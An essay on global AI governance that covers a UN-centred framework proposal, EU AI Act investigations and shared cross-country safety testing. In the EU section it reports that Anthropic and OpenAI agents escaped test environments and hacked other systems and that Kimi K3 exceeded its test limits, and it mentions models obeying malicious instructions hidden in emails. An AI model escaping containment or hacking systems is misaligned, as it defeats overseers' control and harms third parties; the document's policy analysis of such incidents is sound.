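*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a body much more powerful than any that exists now. The paper is dated November 2025 but appeared on a preprint server only in November 2026. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation.

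Most of the contributors came from Chinese institutions and companies, including Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and two state media companies. The contributors also include academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but no American AI developer took part. Everyone in the writing group belonged to a Chinese institution or to the conference.

Under the proposal, the UN General Assembly would authorise a platform to set standards and oversee how states apply them. International conventions could gradually make some of its rules binding. The UN scientific panel would help warn of new dangers. Technical experts would discuss routine dangers, and political leaders would meet about the most serious. Companies would have to assess risks in a standard way and share the results.

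Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticise export controls, "technological blockades" and rules written by "small cliques". They don't name the United States in those passages, though the best-known measures of this kind are American. They describe China's regulations as a way of reducing risk, but don't discuss the political censorship those regulations require. They recommend international coordination over chips and computing power, which would help China more than almost any other country, and prefer a forum in which the United States recently lost a vote 117 to 2.

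Recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but some of that increase probably reflects increased press coverage. The figures, which are cited as evidence of growing danger, come from a database that relies on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and journalists wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT appeared.

But the plan would also place burdens on China. Outside reviewers would regularly and publicly judge whether each country had kept its promises, and Alibaba and MiniMax would have to report risks they can now keep private. The plan does better on the same-standard test than its language about cliques might suggest. Beijing might not accept it, because Chinese officials usually defend national sovereignty and the paper does not commit them to anything.

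### Can Europe act as a referee?

The European Commission can already make companies act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

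The AI Act applies to every provider in the EU market, including Chinese and European ones, but the first reported targets of investigation are both American. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

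This is arguably neutral, because the Commission seems to be responding to what the companies did. The accidents were serious, and ignoring them because the developers came from a friendly country would be favouritism. The EU also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply alliance, in June, so it is unlikely to be acting for Beijing.

The European Commission's impartiality is open to doubt because Europe has its own interests. Strict enforcement falls mainly on foreign companies and may give the French company Mistral an advantage. The Commission also relies on much the same evidence as the UN panel. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their accidents, and a developer that hid similar ones would have attracted less attention. If companies are investigated for the accidents they report but not for those they hide, other companies may disclose less, and those that already disclose least will benefit.

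The Act may also be easier to enforce against closed American products, because Europeans who have already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could keep using it after the Commission restricts it.

The companies also have a legal objection. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research, which would put this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. A court could settle that question without deciding whether the Commission was biased.

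Two planned investigations are too few to show a pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went beyond the limits of its tests, though that is less serious than breaking into somebody else's computers. If a Chinese or French developer's agents did the same damage and the Commission did not investigate, the charge of bias would be hard to rebut. The Commission could make its position more convincing now by publishing the conditions that trigger an investigation and requiring every developer on the European market to report such accidents.

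### One safety test for every model

Another proposal is to give all models the same test, whichever country they come from. The Just Security article on Chinese AI suggested doing this for the American market and counting any model that passed as safe. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to develop testing platforms and sets of questions together, and to recognise each other's standards. A developer could then have its model tested once instead of separately in each country, and no government could invent a special requirement for a rival.

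A shared test would have to leave out political opinions. China requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, and American agencies may refuse to buy a model that does, so no chatbot could satisfy both governments. They are more likely to agree that a model shouldn't help an amateur make a pathogen or obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Developers could train their models on published test questions, but a rival would have to take secret ones on trust, as outsiders already do with CAISI's private tasks. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers have built early versions of secure systems that run a test without revealing its data. That might protect the questions, but somebody still has to write them. States would probably also insist on running the most sensitive biological and cyber tests themselves.

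Testing the model alone would also miss part of the danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wants assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The same model might be harmless in one company's well-guarded laboratory but escape from another's. A single test would therefore have to include the developer's safeguards, so testers would need to inspect companies as well as their models.

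None of the five bodies could run such a test for the whole world today, but rivals could try a small version without creating anything new. CAISI and CAICT could each download the same American and Chinese open-weight models, ask them the same agreed questions and publish the scores on the same day. Neither would need a developer's permission or access to the other's computers. If their scores differed, outsiders could repeat the test to see whose were wrong.
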